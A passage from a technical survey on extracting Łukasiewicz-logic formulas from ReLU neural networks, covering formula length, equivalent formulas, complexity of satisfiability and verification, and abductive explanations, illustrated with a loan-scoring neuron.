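σ(f) = (1/s) · [σ(sf) + σ(sf − 1) + … + σ(sf − s + 1)],

and every neuron on the right has integer weights, so the earlier identity applies to it. The division operation δs of Rational Łukasiewicz logic supplies the factor 1/s, and ⊕ adds up the parts.

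Take the neuron σ(x1 − x2/2), which subtracts half the debt from the income. Here s is 2, and the two integer neurons are σ(2x1 − x2) and σ(2x1 − x2 − 1). The formula is

δ2[((x1 ⊙ ¬x2) ⊕ x1) ⊙ (x1 ⊕ ¬x2)] ⊕ δ2[x1 ⊙ (x1 ⊙ ¬x2)].

For income 0.8 and debt 0.4, the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0.2, so the result is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is correct. But the formula is long for a neuron with two inputs. A neuron whose weights have two decimals can split into a hundred neurons, with weights up to a hundred times as large.

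For real weights there is no common denominator, so the identity itself has to change. Instead of a full unit of x1, one removes mx1, where m is any number above 0 and up to 1:

σ(f) = (σ(f − mx1) ⊕ mx1) ⊙ σ(f − mx1 + 1).

For instance, subtracting 1, 1 and 0.7 reduces a weight of 2.7 to zero. Multiplication by m is one of the scalar connectives of Riesz logic.

This version also handles σ(x1 − x2/2), and much better. Removing x1 leaves x1 ⊙ σ(1 − x2/2), which is

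x1 ⊙ ¬(½x2).

For the same applicant, that is 0.8 ⊙ 0.8 = 0.6. The short formula also belongs to Rational Łukasiewicz logic, since ½x2 is δ2x2. Rational weights therefore don't need to be put over a common denominator, as long as the reader accepts fractions inside the formula.

### Regions and side conditions

Preto and Finger divide up the space of inputs instead of the network. Their networks have rational weights, with ReLUs in the middle layers and clipped ReLUs at the output. For any input, each ReLU is either off, and outputs 0, or on, and outputs its total unchanged. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network is a linear function. The first step of the translation lists these linear pieces and the region of inputs where each one applies.

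Take the earlier network with two inputs, whose middle neurons compute (4/3)x1 − x2 and x1 − x2 + 1/2 and whose last neuron adds their outputs to a bias of 1/2. It has four regions:

| Region | Output |
|---|---|
| x2 ≤ (7/6)x1 | 1 |
| (7/6)x1 ≤ x2 ≤ (4/3)x1 | 1 + (7/3)x1 − 2x2 |
| (4/3)x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 + 1/2 | 1 + x1 − x2 |
| x2 ≥ x1 + 1/2 | 1/2 |

The inputs 1/8 and 1/2 belong to the third region, where the output is 1 + 1/8 − 1/2 = 5/8. For a network this small, the table is arguably a better explanation than any formula.

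The second step turns the table into a formula φ of plain Łukasiewicz logic and a set Φ of side conditions, which supply the fractions. The condition that fixed the extra variable Z at 1/3 has a general form. For the constant 1/b, one requires that

Z ↔ ¬(Z ⊕ … ⊕ Z), with b − 1 copies of Z in the brackets,

has degree 1. Both sides then have the same degree. If the copies added up to 1 or more, the right side would be 0, so Z would be 0 and the copies would add up to 0, which is a contradiction. Their sum is therefore below 1, and the condition becomes Z = 1 − (b − 1)Z, or Z = 1/b. For b = 4, the condition is Z ↔ ¬(Z ⊕ Z ⊕ Z), and Z ⊕ Z ⊕ Z then gives the constant 3/4.

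The same trick can divide an input. Suppose that Z is already fixed at 1/2. If a further variable Y must satisfy Y ⊕ Y ↔ x1 and also must not exceed Z, then Y can only be x1/2. (Without the second requirement, x1 = 1 would allow any Y from 1/2 upwards.)

For a pair of φ and Φ to be correct, the truth degree of φ must equal the network's output whenever the side conditions in Φ hold. For every input, some choice of the extra variables must also satisfy these conditions, since otherwise the pair would define no output for that input. A network with several outputs needs one such pair for each output.

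The second step takes polynomial time in the size of the table, but the table can be enormous. Each ReLU is on or off, so n of them allow up to 2^n combinations, or about a million for 20 neurons. Many combinations never occur (in the two-input network, the first middle neuron is never on while the second is off), but Preto and Finger acknowledge that the number of regions may still grow exponentially with the number of neurons. They add that the regions sometimes need to be divided further before the second step gives an exact result.

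They therefore planned a direct translation that would follow the network's neurons and take polynomial time. Side conditions suit this well because an extra variable can stand for each neuron's output, with a condition that links it to the neurons before it. The translation then doesn't have to list regions or copy one formula into another. However, the hidden neurons would reappear in the explanation as unnamed variables, as they do in the substitution graph.

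### Older methods that start from the function

Two older methods also start from the linear pieces of a function and do not use the network that computes it. Both come from constructive proofs of McNaughton's theorem, and Zhang and Bölcskei describe them as procedures for functions of one variable.

The hyperplane method clips each linear piece to the range from 0 to 1, translates it into a formula using the identity above, and combines the resulting formulas with minimum and maximum. For the hat function, this gives (x ⊕ x) ∧ (¬x ⊕ ¬x).

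The Schauder hat method instead builds the function from small tent-shaped functions. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 finely enough to write each tent using minimum and maximum, then adds the tents with ⊕. The hat function is the sum of two copies of the tent min(x, 1 − x), so its formula is (x ∧ ¬x) ⊕ (x ∧ ¬x). At x = 0.6, this gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

These methods give the same formula for a function no matter which network computes it. This can be an advantage if the network's structure is an accident of training, but the methods also discard any useful structure, which often makes the formulas longer.

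### Training the network to be readable

*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction using Łukasiewicz Logics* (Leandro, 2016) instead changes the training, with the aim of producing a network of clipped ReLUs whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 and whose biases are integers. Many such neurons can be translated into formulas by counting their positive weights, p, and negative weights, n. If the bias is 1 − p, the neuron is an "and" of its inputs, with "not" before those that have negative weights. If the bias is n, it is an "or" of the same terms. The loan neuron has two positive weights and a bias of −1, so it means x1 ⊙ ¬x2 ⊙ x3. With a bias of 1, it would mean x1 ⊕ ¬x2 ⊕ x3.

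Ordinary training doesn't produce whole-number weights, so Leandro added a step called "soft crystallization", which pushes each weight and bias towards a whole number after every update. For example, a weight of 0.8 moves to about 0.90, and a weight of 0.2 to about 0.10. When training ends, the method rounds any remaining fractions and prunes the connections that contribute least to accuracy. If the resulting network performs badly, the method starts again with new random weights or a larger network. The training algorithm inverts a matrix at every update, which Leandro (2016), in *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics*, considered impractical beyond a few thousand weights.

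Some neurons with weights of −1, 0 and 1 are neither an "and" nor an "or". The relaxed loan neuron, σ(x1 − x2 + x3), is one of them, because its bias is 0 and its weights would require a bias of −1 for an "and" or 1 for an "or". By McNaughton's theorem every such neuron still has a formula, and Zhang and Bölcskei's method finds one, though it has to use some variables more than once. Leandro called such neurons "unrepresentable" and mistakenly concluded that these networks have more expressive power than Łukasiewicz logic.

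Leandro replaces these neurons with the most similar formula that uses each variable once. One candidate for the relaxed loan neuron is ¬x2 ⊙ (x1 ⊕ x3), meaning "low debt, and high income or long record". When all inputs are 0 or 1, the formula agrees with the neuron in seven of the eight cases. They differ for an applicant with high income, a long record and high debt, who gets 1 from the neuron and 0 from the formula. The approximation is far easier to read than the exact formula, but it would give this applicant a false explanation.

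As a test, Leandro tried to recover known formulas from their truth tables. One of them joined four rules with ⊙:

- if x4 and x5, then x6
- if x1 and x5, then x2
- if x1 and x2, then x3
- if x6, then x4

The original formula has six variables with four truth values each, so its truth table has 4,096 rows. The trained network matched all of them, and its neurons could be read as a formula equivalent to the original. Three of the hidden neurons measured how badly a rule was broken. For instance, one computed x6 ⊙ ¬x4, which is the amount by which x6 exceeds x4.

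The method allowed three hidden layers and could not recover formulas that needed more. When Leandro joined the first two rules with ⊕ instead of ⊙, the resulting formula matched the original on the values 0 and 1 but differed slightly in between, so a network can learn the right two-valued rule and still get the intermediate truth values wrong.

Leandro also used a standard data set of 8,124 mushrooms, edible or poisonous, treating it as a truth table. The simplest formula joined two conditions with "or", and each condition joined three attributes with "and". It misclassified 48 mushrooms, for a reported accuracy of 98.9%. A longer formula misclassified 32. These errors were counted on the same data used to find the formulas, so they don't measure how well the formulas would classify new mushrooms.

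Other networks reached perfect accuracy but were harder to read. One of them had three "unrepresentable" neurons, a kind that Leandro found more often as the required accuracy rose. Leandro later took a network with the same weights, replaced the three neurons, and compared the resulting formula with the network on inputs with five truth values. The similarity score was 0.73, which corresponds to an average error of about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacements that each look harmless can therefore combine to produce a formula that describes the whole network poorly.

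In a further test, Leandro generated data from two small artificial machines whose states had truth degrees, and tried to predict the final states from the input. The formulas were exact for the machine without loops. Most of those for the machine with loops were approximate, with similarity scores between 0.94 and 0.996.

Leandro's method is useful for someone who has data and wants a logical rule. A bank that already uses a trained network would have to replace it, and the new network's formula would not explain the old network's decisions.

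## How long do the formulas get, and which equivalent formula counts as the explanation?

The loan formula contains each of its three inputs once, so no formula for that neuron could be shorter. Most neurons need much longer formulas. The length depends on the weights, the bias and the arrangement of the layers. Even when two networks compute the same function, one can produce a formula with 256 variables and the other a formula with 55 million.

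### The length for one neuron

Each extraction step turns a neuron into one variable and two simpler neurons. From this, Zhang and Bölcskei prove that the formula for a neuron with integer weights has length at most 2^m − 1, where m is the sum of the weights' absolute values. A neuron with m = 1 is a single variable or its negation. Each further unit of weight can double the length and add 1, so the bound runs 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. The loan neuron has m = 3, so the bound allows a length of up to 7.

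Its formula has length 3 because some of the simpler neurons are constant and contain no variables. Allowing for these constants gives the exact length. If the lowest total the neuron can receive is −k, and the neuron itself is not constant, the extraction produces a formula of length

C(m + 1, k + 1) − 1,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. (The length plus 1 is always the sum of the two simpler neurons' lengths, each plus 1, and this is the rule that builds Pascal's triangle.) The loan neuron's lowest total is −2, so the length is C(4, 3) − 1 = 3. For the relaxed loan neuron, σ(x1 − x2 + x3), the lowest total is −1 and the length is C(4, 2) − 1 = 5.

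A plain "and" or "or" of m inputs always has length m, but neurons between these two cases can have much longer formulas. For example, the formula extracted from a neuron that adds ten inputs, subtracts ten others and has no bias has length 352,715, although "add up the reasons for and subtract the reasons against" describes the neuron completely.

The simple procedure may not give the shortest formula. For neurons with a single input, Zhang and Bölcskei cite a 1998 procedure by Stefano Aguzzoli whose formulas grow in length only with the square of the weight. For the neuron σ(20x − 10), the simple procedure gives a formula of length 352,715, while the square of the weight is 400.

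### Deep and shallow networks

Applying the hat function to its own output gives a function with two teeth, and applying it again gives four. In general, s applications give a sawtooth with 2^s linear pieces, which a deep network can compute by stacking s copies of the hat network. The hat formula contains x four times, so each further copy multiplies the length by 4, and the formula for the whole stack has length 4^s.

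A shallow network can compute the same sawtooth with a single hidden layer of 2^s neurons. The hidden neurons compute σ(2^s·x), σ(2^s·x − 1), σ(2^s·x − 2) and so on, and the output neuron alternately adds and subtracts their outputs. Zhang and Bölcskei put the length of this network's formula on the order of 2^(2^(s+1)). For s = 3 that is 65,536, compared with 64 for the deep network, and for s = 4 it is about 4.3 billion, compared with 256. They conclude that depth has a benefit in terms of logic, because the formula for a deep network keeps the network's layered structure and is therefore short.

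The figure for the shallow network rests on the upper bound for single neurons, so it is too high. An exact count gives 6,865 for s = 3 and about 55 million for s = 4. The growth is still double exponential, but most of it comes from the way the procedure treats the output neuron. It removes the inputs one at a time as if they were unrelated. In fact the first hidden neuron's output, y1, is never below the second's, y2, and y1 − y2 is exactly the first tooth. The next two neurons give the second tooth in the same way, and no two teeth overlap. The output neuron is therefore equal to

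(y1 ⊙ ¬y2) ⊕ (y3 ⊙ ¬y4) ⊕ …,

which uses each hidden neuron once. With this formula for the output, the total length falls to 502 for s = 3 and 131,054 for s = 4.

Aguzzoli's procedure applies to the hidden neurons but not to the output neuron, which has 2^s inputs. Using it on the hidden neurons reduces the length of the whole formula to the order of 8^s.

| Source of the sawtooth formula | s = 3 | s = 4 |
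|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 64 | 256 |
| Shallow network, published order of growth | 65,536 | 4,294,967,296 |
| Shallow network, exact count | 6,865 | 54,798,889 |
| Shallow network, output written as a sum of teeth | 502 | 131,054 |
| The same with Aguzzoli's procedure, order of growth | 512 | 4,096 |

The deep network still gives the shortest formula. But the gap between 4^s and 8^s is far smaller than one between an exponential and a double exponential, so the simple procedure accounts for nearly all of the published difference. The sawtooth is also an extreme case, as Zhang and Bölcskei acknowledge, because it consists only of repeated composition. With two or more inputs, the comparison isn't always possible, because some functions have no equivalent shallow network.

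### Tests on random formulas

To test less convenient functions, Zhang and Bölcskei generated random formulas in one variable, with lengths from 4 to 14 and 500 runs for each length. They then extracted a new formula for the same function using the hyperplane method, the Schauder hat method, and their own method applied to a deep and to a shallow network. The deep network gave the shortest formulas on average at every length, and these were almost exactly as long as the originals. The lengths from the other three extractions depended mainly on how many times the function changed slope.

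In another test, up to five random formulas of length 2 or 3 were nested inside one another. The length of the extracted formulas grew exponentially with the number of nested formulas under every method, but those from the deep network stayed much shorter. Random formulas with three variables were also extracted at nearly their original length.

However, each deep network in the first test was built from the random formula itself, by joining small networks for ⊕, ⊙ and ¬. The extraction largely reversed this construction, so it should be expected to recover the original length. Zhang and Bölcskei suggest that their method can preserve algebraic structure that a trained network has learned from its data. This remains open because the tests included no trained networks, and a trained network might not contain a short formula at all.

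### Naming repeated parts

Even the deep network's formula soon becomes unmanageable, because substitution copies a neuron's entire formula into every place that uses its output. Ten stacked hats need only 30 clipped neurons, but the formula has a length of 1,048,576.

The remedy is to keep the substitution graph, which contains each neuron's formula once and names its output. The three neuron formulas of a single hat contain six variables in all, so ten hats need 60 instead of a million.

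Naming doesn't solve every problem of size. The extraction begins by splitting each neuron with a large output into several clipped copies, and Preto and Finger point out that the number of copies can grow exponentially. Their construction avoids the splitting by dividing each neuron's weights and bias by M, the highest value the neuron could output, and multiplying its outgoing weights by M to compensate.

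In their two-input network, the middle neurons can output values up to 4/3 and 3/2. After the division they compute σ(x1 − (3/4)x2) and σ((2/3)x1 − (2/3)x2 + 1/3), and the last neuron multiplies their outputs by 4/3 and 3/2. For the inputs 1/8 and 1/2, the middle neurons now output 0 and 1/12. The last neuron computes (3/2)(1/12) + 1/2 = 5/8, the same as before.

Names also shorten a neuron's formula when it repeats a statement. To join 100 copies of a statement with ⊕, one names the formula for 2 copies, uses that name twice to define the formula for 4, and continues doubling up to 64, then joins the names for 64, 32 and 4 copies. All these names are defined by the same kind of side conditions that supply the fractions. Preto and Finger prove that the resulting logical twin has polynomial size and can be built in polynomial time.

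The construction was tested on randomly generated networks with up to ten hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the translation took less than five seconds on average. The splitting method is faster than listing all the regions, but it produced larger twins on smaller networks with five hidden layers of up to seven neurons.

But polynomial size can still be very large. A network with 50 inputs, ten hidden layers of 50 neurons and one output has 25,050 connections, and the corresponding formula must include every one of them. Naming therefore keeps the formula from becoming much larger than the network, but doesn't make it shorter than the network. This helps considerably with verification by computer, but very little if a person wanted something simpler than the network.

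### Short formulas with many numbers

Length counts variables and ignores numbers, so a formula can also be short because the numbers contain most of the information. Suppose that the bank gives income a weight of 0.4, record 0.3 and debt −0.5, so that the neuron is σ(0.4x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.3x3). In Riesz logic, this becomes

(0.4x1 ⊕ 0.3x3) ⊙ ¬(0.5x2).

The formula has length 3, just like the original loan formula, but only because Riesz logic copies the weights into it.

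Putting the weights over a common denominator instead gives ten neurons with the integer weights 4, −5 and 3. Three of them are constant, and the formulas for the other seven have a total length of 5,804. These formulas use repetition in place of decimal coefficients. It is obvious from the original weights that debt counts for slightly more than income, but no reader would notice this from the formulas. Lengths are therefore comparable only between formulas that use the same logic.

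### Two formulas for one function

Suppose that a score is the larger of two truth degrees, max(x1, x2). One ReLU network computes x1 − x2 and x2 in its hidden layer and adds the results. Another computes x2 − x1 and x1 and adds those. In their later paper, Zhang and Bölcskei extract a different formula from each:

- x2 ⊕ (x1 ⊙ ¬x2)
- x1 ⊕ ¬(¬x2 ⊕ x1)

Let x1 stand for high income and x2 for a long credit record, with degrees 0.7 and 0.6. The first formula starts from the record and adds any amount by which income exceeds it, giving 0.6 + 0.1. The second starts from income and adds any amount by which the record exceeds it, giving 0.7 + 0. Both equal 0.7, and both formulas are correct for every applicant. But a reader of the first formula would attribute most of the score to the record, while a reader of the second would attribute all of it to income.

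The axioms of Łukasiewicz logic turn one formula into the other in five steps:

1. Swap the two sides of ⊕: (x1 ⊙ ¬x2) ⊕ x2
2. Apply the axiom (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x: (x2 ⊙ ¬x1) ⊕ x1
3. Add a double negation: (¬¬x2 ⊙ ¬x1) ⊕ x1
4. Replace "not p and not q" with "not (p or q)": ¬(¬x2 ⊕ x1) ⊕ x1
5. Swap the two sides of ⊕: x1 ⊕ ¬(¬x2 ⊕ x1)

Only the second step does any real work. Both sides of its axiom are ways of writing the maximum.

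C. C. Chang's completeness theorem, from the late 1950s, guarantees that if two Łukasiewicz formulas have the same truth degree for all inputs, finitely many applications of the axioms turn one into the other. Zhang and Bölcskei use this theorem to prove that two non-degenerate networks with integer weights compute the same function exactly when the axioms can turn one network's formula into the other's. In a non-degenerate network, every hidden neuron is off for some input and on for another, no two neurons in a layer do the same thing, and every hidden neuron has a nonzero outgoing weight. Additional axioms for division extend the result to rational weights, and axioms for real multipliers extend it to real weights.

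One can carry out the derivation on the substitution graphs themselves with three operations: rewriting the formula at a single node, merging a layer into the next, and splitting a layer in two. In the example, the second step requires merging two layers first, because the left side of the axiom spans both. The merged node computes the maximum, which no single clipped neuron can do. The intermediate graphs therefore don't always correspond to networks, although the first and last do.

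### Simplifying and choosing

For someone trying to explain a network, the theorem provides a reliable way to simplify. Zhang and Bölcskei give the example

(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y)).

Regrouping the second half gives (x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y). A statement and its negation always combine to 0 under ⊙, so this half is 0 and only x ⊙ y remains. The length falls from 6 to 2, and the corresponding network loses a branch that had no effect.

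More simplifications are possible if the inputs take only a few values. If every input is 0 or 1, for instance, x ⊕ x and x ⊙ x both simplify to x. The hat formula then reduces to x ⊙ ¬x, which is always 0. That is correct at 0 and 1 but omits the hat's whole peak between them, so such a simplification is safe only if no intermediate values occur.

The theorem guarantees that a derivation exists but doesn't give an efficient way to find it. In two-valued logic, fixed rewriting rules turn any two equivalent formulas into the same standard form, up to the order of its terms. Zhang and Bölcskei know of no such rules for Łukasiewicz logic with infinitely many truth values. One can list all derivations from the first formula until the second appears, but this could take extremely long. It also requires knowing the second formula in advance, which someone still looking for a readable explanation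 doesn't.

Each non-degenerate network has its own substitution graph, so the graph of the network in use is a natural candidate if the aim is to describe how that network computes its answers. But every equivalent formula is equally correct as an explanation of which applicants get which scores, so that aim gives no reason to prefer the network's own graph.

Another idea is to find the smallest network for the function and use its formula. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that this doesn't always settle which formula to choose. Almost every ReLU architecture, namely any with at least two neurons in the input layer and in each hidden layer, has a whole region of weight settings for which the function determines the weights, apart from reordering and rescaling neurons. But the paper also constructs a region where no neuron can be removed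 and the weights can still vary in other ways without changing the function, so even the smallest network of the given design is not unique there.

Choosing the shortest formula doesn't settle which one is the explanation either. Both formulas for the maximum have length 3, and no shorter formula made of ⊕, ⊙ and ¬ expresses it. Allowing the symbol ∨ for the maximum would give x1 ∨ x2, which is shorter and favors neither input. The axioms allow this abbreviation but provide no basis for preferring it to others, so someone has to decide that readers already understand "the larger of the two".

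## How hard is it to compute answers from the formulas?

Scoring one applicant is much easier than answering questions about all possible applicants, such as whether a small change in income could ever overturn a clear approval. Every known exact method for answering these questions takes exponential time in the worst case. Most of this difficulty comes from the networks and would remain if they were analyzed without logic.

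### Satisfiability and entailment

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of truth degrees for its variables gives it degree 1. A set of premises entails a conclusion if the conclusion has degree 1 whenever all the premises do. Daniele Mundici proved in 1987 that satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic is NP-complete, and entailment is coNP-complete. Both problems have the same complexity in Boolean logic.

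A Łukasiewicz variable has infinitely many possible values, while a Boolean variable has only two. Trying only 0 and 1 can therefore miss the value that gives a Łukasiewicz formula degree 1. For example, the hat formula, (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), has degree 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and reaches degree 1 only at x = 1/2.

A translation that Reiner Hähnle published in the 1990s shows why the extra values do so little harm. It gives every part of the formula its own numerical variable. If z stands for x ⊕ y, there are two cases: either z is x + y, or the cap applies and z is 1. A further variable b, which must be 0 or 1, records the case:

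- z ≤ 1 and z ≤ x + y
- z ≥ x + y − b
- z ≥ b

If b = 0, these inequalities force z = x + y. If b = 1, they force z = 1 and require x + y to be at least 1. Negation needs just the equation z = 1 − x, and ⊙ can be built from ⊕ and ¬. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Once every b has a value, only ordinary linear inequalities remain, and computers can solve those in polynomial time. A correct list of values for b is therefore a short proof that the formula is satisfiable, which puts the problem in NP. Finding the list is hard because a formula with 40 "or"s allows 2^40 possible lists, about a trillion. Good solvers rule out many lists at once, but none is known to do so in every case.

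Łukasiewicz satisfiability is also at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability. The formula x ∨ ¬x, where ∨ is the maximum, has degree 1 only if x is 0 or 1. Requiring the formula to have degree 1 for every variable therefore turns a Łukasiewicz problem into a Boolean one. Inoue and Kozhemiachenko use this technique in several proofs.

An entailment fails if some assignment of truth degrees gives every premise degree 1 and the conclusion a lower degree. One such counterexample is enough to prove that it fails, but if the entailment holds, there may be no short way to confirm it.

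### How much of the cost comes from the network

A ReLU also has two cases, on and off. The reachability problem is to decide whether any allowed input leads a network to a given output. Guy Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even with only one hidden layer.

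Reachability and Łukasiewicz satisfiability are in effect the same problem. Every Łukasiewicz connective is a neuron with a clipped ReLU, so a formula is a network, and it is satisfiable exactly when that network can output 1. In the other direction, Preto and Finger's translation turns a question about a network into one about formulas that are only polynomially larger. Using the logic therefore adds at most a polynomial factor to the worst case.

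A poor translation can add far more. The older method starts from the network's linear regions, whose number, m, can be exponential. It then solves about m² linear programs, and checking that the result is exact can take up to 2m³ more. One of Preto and Finger's random networks, with five hidden layers of seven neurons, had 638 regions. That means about 407,000 linear programs to build the formulas and up to 519 million to check them. (The check matters, although failures are rare: 3 of their 700 networks failed it.)

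Worst-case results also don't show how hard typical formulas are. Experiments with randomly generated Łukasiewicz formulas have found a "phase transition", where a small increase in the number of conditions takes formulas from nearly always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable. The hardest cases of such problems tend to lie near this transition. But formulas from trained networks are not random, so only tests can show how hard they are.

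### Writing the questions as formulas

Preto and Finger encode two kinds of question about a network with one output. Both encodings use the Łukasiewicz "if … then", written →. The formula p → q has degree 1 exactly when the degree of p is at most the degree of q, so it works as a ≤ sign.

For reachability, let φ be the network's formula and Φ its side conditions. The network can output at least a/b exactly when

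Φ and (a/b → φ)

can all have degree 1 together. The fraction a/b is itself a formula, whose value comes from a side condition like the one that fixed Z at 1/3.

Further conditions can narrow the question. To ask whether the loan neuron can give a score of 0.5 to someone with a debt of at least 0.6, one adds 3/5 → x2 to

1/2 → x1 ⊙ (x3 ⊙ ¬x2).

A solver would report that no combination of income, debt and record satisfies both formulas. If one did, the solver could return it as an example.

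Robustness is about small changes. Suppose the network says "yes" to outputs of 0.5 or more. Preto and Finger call it robust if an output of at least some higher threshold t never falls below 0.5 when each input changes by at most ε. Their encoding needs a second copy of the network, φ′ with side conditions Φ′, that runs on changed inputs X1′, …, Xn′. The premises are

- Φ and Φ′
- t → φ, so the original output is at least t
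- Pi → ε for each input i, so the size of the change, Pi, is at most ε
- (Xi′ ↔ Xi ⊕ Pi) ∨ (Xi′ ↔ Xi ⊙ ¬Pi), so the changed input is either Xi plus Pi or Xi minus Pi, kept between 0 and 1

and the conclusion is 1/2 → φ′. The network is robust exactly when the premises entail the conclusion.

For the loan neuron with ε = 0.1, changes in the three inputs can lower the score by at most 0.3, so the entailment holds for t = 0.8. It fails for t = 0.75, because an applicant with income 0.95, debt 0.1 and record 0.9 scores 0.75, but if the inputs change to 0.85, 0.2 and 0.8, the score drops to 0.45 and the applicant loses the loan.

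This kind of robustness is global because it covers every possible input. Verification tools more often check local robustness, which concerns small changes to one given input. Checking it requires only one copy of the network and a far smaller set of inputs.

### What solvers have managed

Preto, Manyà and Finger (*Benchmarking Łukasiewicz logic solvers with properties of neural networks*, 2023) ran existing Łukasiewicz solvers on such questions. They produced the formulas with the older translation through regions, so the results don't directly apply to the newer, more compact formulas. For the compact formulas, Preto and Finger timed only the translation and left testing solvers to future work.

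*Logical Approximation and Formal Verification of Neural Networks* demonstrates the full process in a small case study. Lobo, Finger and Preto trained a network on the XOR function, which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. They sampled 250 points from the network, fitted linear pieces to them, and filled the gaps with triangles to make the result continuous. They then translated this approximation into formulas and gave the questions to a solver that combines logical search with arithmetic.

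The outcome depended on the order in which the fitting program received the points. Sorting them by the first input produced too many linear pieces for the solver to handle. Sorting them by x1 − x2 produced three pieces and four triangles, and the solver answered every question. It found that the output can take each of the values 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. It also found that an output of at least 0.75 stays at or above 0.5 if each input changes by up to 0.25, but can fall below 0.5 if the changes reach 0.3.

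These answers are exact for the approximation, but the study gives no bound on how far the approximation is from the network. Choosing the successful order also relied on knowing in advance what XOR looks like. The gap-filling scales poorly too. Lobo and colleagues point out that two triangles fill a gap with two inputs, but with seven inputs it takes at least 1,175 pieces.

Programs designed for network verification handle far larger networks. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), one of them, alpha-beta-CROWN, won the field's yearly competition from 2021 to 2024. The competition's test problems have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The comparison is not quite fair, since those problems concern small changes to a single image.

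Dedicated network verifiers and general-purpose solvers use different methods, but the problems they solve are in the same complexity class. In 2012, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella found that general-purpose solvers could not handle more than about 20 hidden neurons when given the whole network as one formula. A dedicated verifier instead goes through the network layer by layer and calculates a range for each neuron's total input. If the range lies entirely above or below zero, the verifier doesn't need to split that ReLU into two cases. This is true of many neurons when the verifier only considers inputs close to a given one. A Łukasiewicz solver could in principle do the same, but the layers are harder to exploit when the network is written as a long list of formulas.

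### Faster but incomplete answers

Another way to save time is to accept that some questions will stay unanswered. If b may be any number from 0 to 1 in Hähnle's inequalities, they only require z to lie between (x + y)/2 and min(1, x + y). For x = y = 0.5, the correct value of x ⊕ y is 1, but the relaxed inequalities allow anything from 0.5 to 1.

The relaxed problem is a linear program, so it can be solved in polynomial time. If it has no solution, neither does the original, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If it has one, the answer is still unknown, because the solution may depend on a value of b between 0 and 1, which the original problem doesn't allow. The solver can then choose one b and examine the cases b = 0 and b = 1 separately. This is called branch and bound, and alpha-beta-CROWN combines it with its own approximations of the ReLU.

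In 2025, Finger and Preto proposed approximating Łukasiewicz logic itself with a form of reasoning that takes polynomial time. They suggest it could be used for incomplete or approximate verification of networks, but they have not yet tried it on the compact formulas.

### Explanation as abduction

Verification answers a specific question that someone already has, but a rejected applicant usually wants to know the reason for the rejection. Logicians call the search for reasons abduction. Given a theory and an observation, the task is to find assumptions that are consistent with the theory and, together with it, entail the observation.

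Inoue and Kozhemiachenko study abduction in Łukasiewicz logic, though not for neural networks. Their main example is the lift whose green light comes on at 1/4 of capacity. It also has a blue light, which is on if the load is at most 2/3. With c for the load, g for green and b for blue, the theory is

- (c ⊕ c ⊕ c ⊕ c) ↔ g
- (¬c ⊕ ¬c ⊕ ¬c) ↔ b

and the observation is g ⊙ b, meaning that both lights are on.

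In Boolean logic, an explanation is usually a list of plain or negated variables. Here that would allow only "the lift is full" or "the lift is empty", and both are wrong, since a full lift turns off the blue light and an empty lift turns off the green one. Earlier work on fuzzy abduction used exact values such as c = 0.4, but then there are infinitely many explanations and no good reason to prefer one. Inoue and Kozhemiachenko therefore use interval terms, which join conditions of the form "c is at least 1/4" or "c is at most 2/3". Each condition is either true or false, although c itself is true to a degree.

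Fixing the permitted boundary values in advance keeps the number of explanations finite. If the lift measures its load in twelfths of capacity, the least restrictive explanation is that c is between 3/12 and 8/12, which is exactly the right range. If it measures in tenths, the least restrictive explanation available is that c is between 3/10 and 6/10.

The same approach works for the loan neuron. The theory defines the score s by s ↔ x1 ⊙ (x3 ⊙ ¬x2), and the observation s ⊕ s has degree 1 when the score is at least 0.5. With boundaries in tenths, one explanation is "income at least 0.9, debt at most 0.2, record at least 0.8", and loosening any condition would break the guarantee. Another is "income at least 0.7, debt at most 0.1, record at least 0.9". There are 21 such explanations, one for each way of dividing a permitted shortfall of 0.5 among the three inputs. An applicant with income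 0.9, debt 0.2 and record 0.8 meets all the conditions of only the first explanation above. An explanation of a particular decision should therefore use only conditions that the applicant meets.

Inoue and Kozhemiachenko determine how hard the main tasks are. The table covers theories made of arbitrary formulas and theories made of "simple clauses", which join plain or negated variables with ⊕.

| Question | Arbitrary formulas | Simple clauses |
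|---|---|---|
| Is this an explanation? | DP-complete | P-complete |
| Is there an explanation? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete |
| Does some explanation use this condition? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete |
| Does every explanation use this condition? | Π₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this explanation the least specific, given the theory? | in Π₂ᴾ | in coNP |

DP is the class of problems that combine one NP question with one coNP question. Checking an explanation is in this class because it requires showing both that the explanation is consistent with the theory and that it entails the observation. Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that would be in NP if any NP question could be answered in a single step, and Π₂ᴾ contains the same problems with "yes" and "no" exchanged. Complete problems for these classes are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial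 time. The last row gives only upper limits because the exact difficulty is unknown.

For arbitrary formulas, Boolean abduction has the same classes, so degrees of truth cost nothing extra here either.

### Why clauses are easier

Restricting a theory to clauses makes answers much easier to compute in Łukasiewicz logic. The clause p ⊕ q has degree 1 exactly when p + q is at least 1, which is a single linear inequality, so a set of simple clauses is a linear program. The restriction doesn't help in Boolean logic, because any Boolean theory can be rewritten as a set of clauses.

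The four clauses

p ⊕ q, ¬p ⊕ q, p ⊕ ¬q, ¬p ⊕ ¬q

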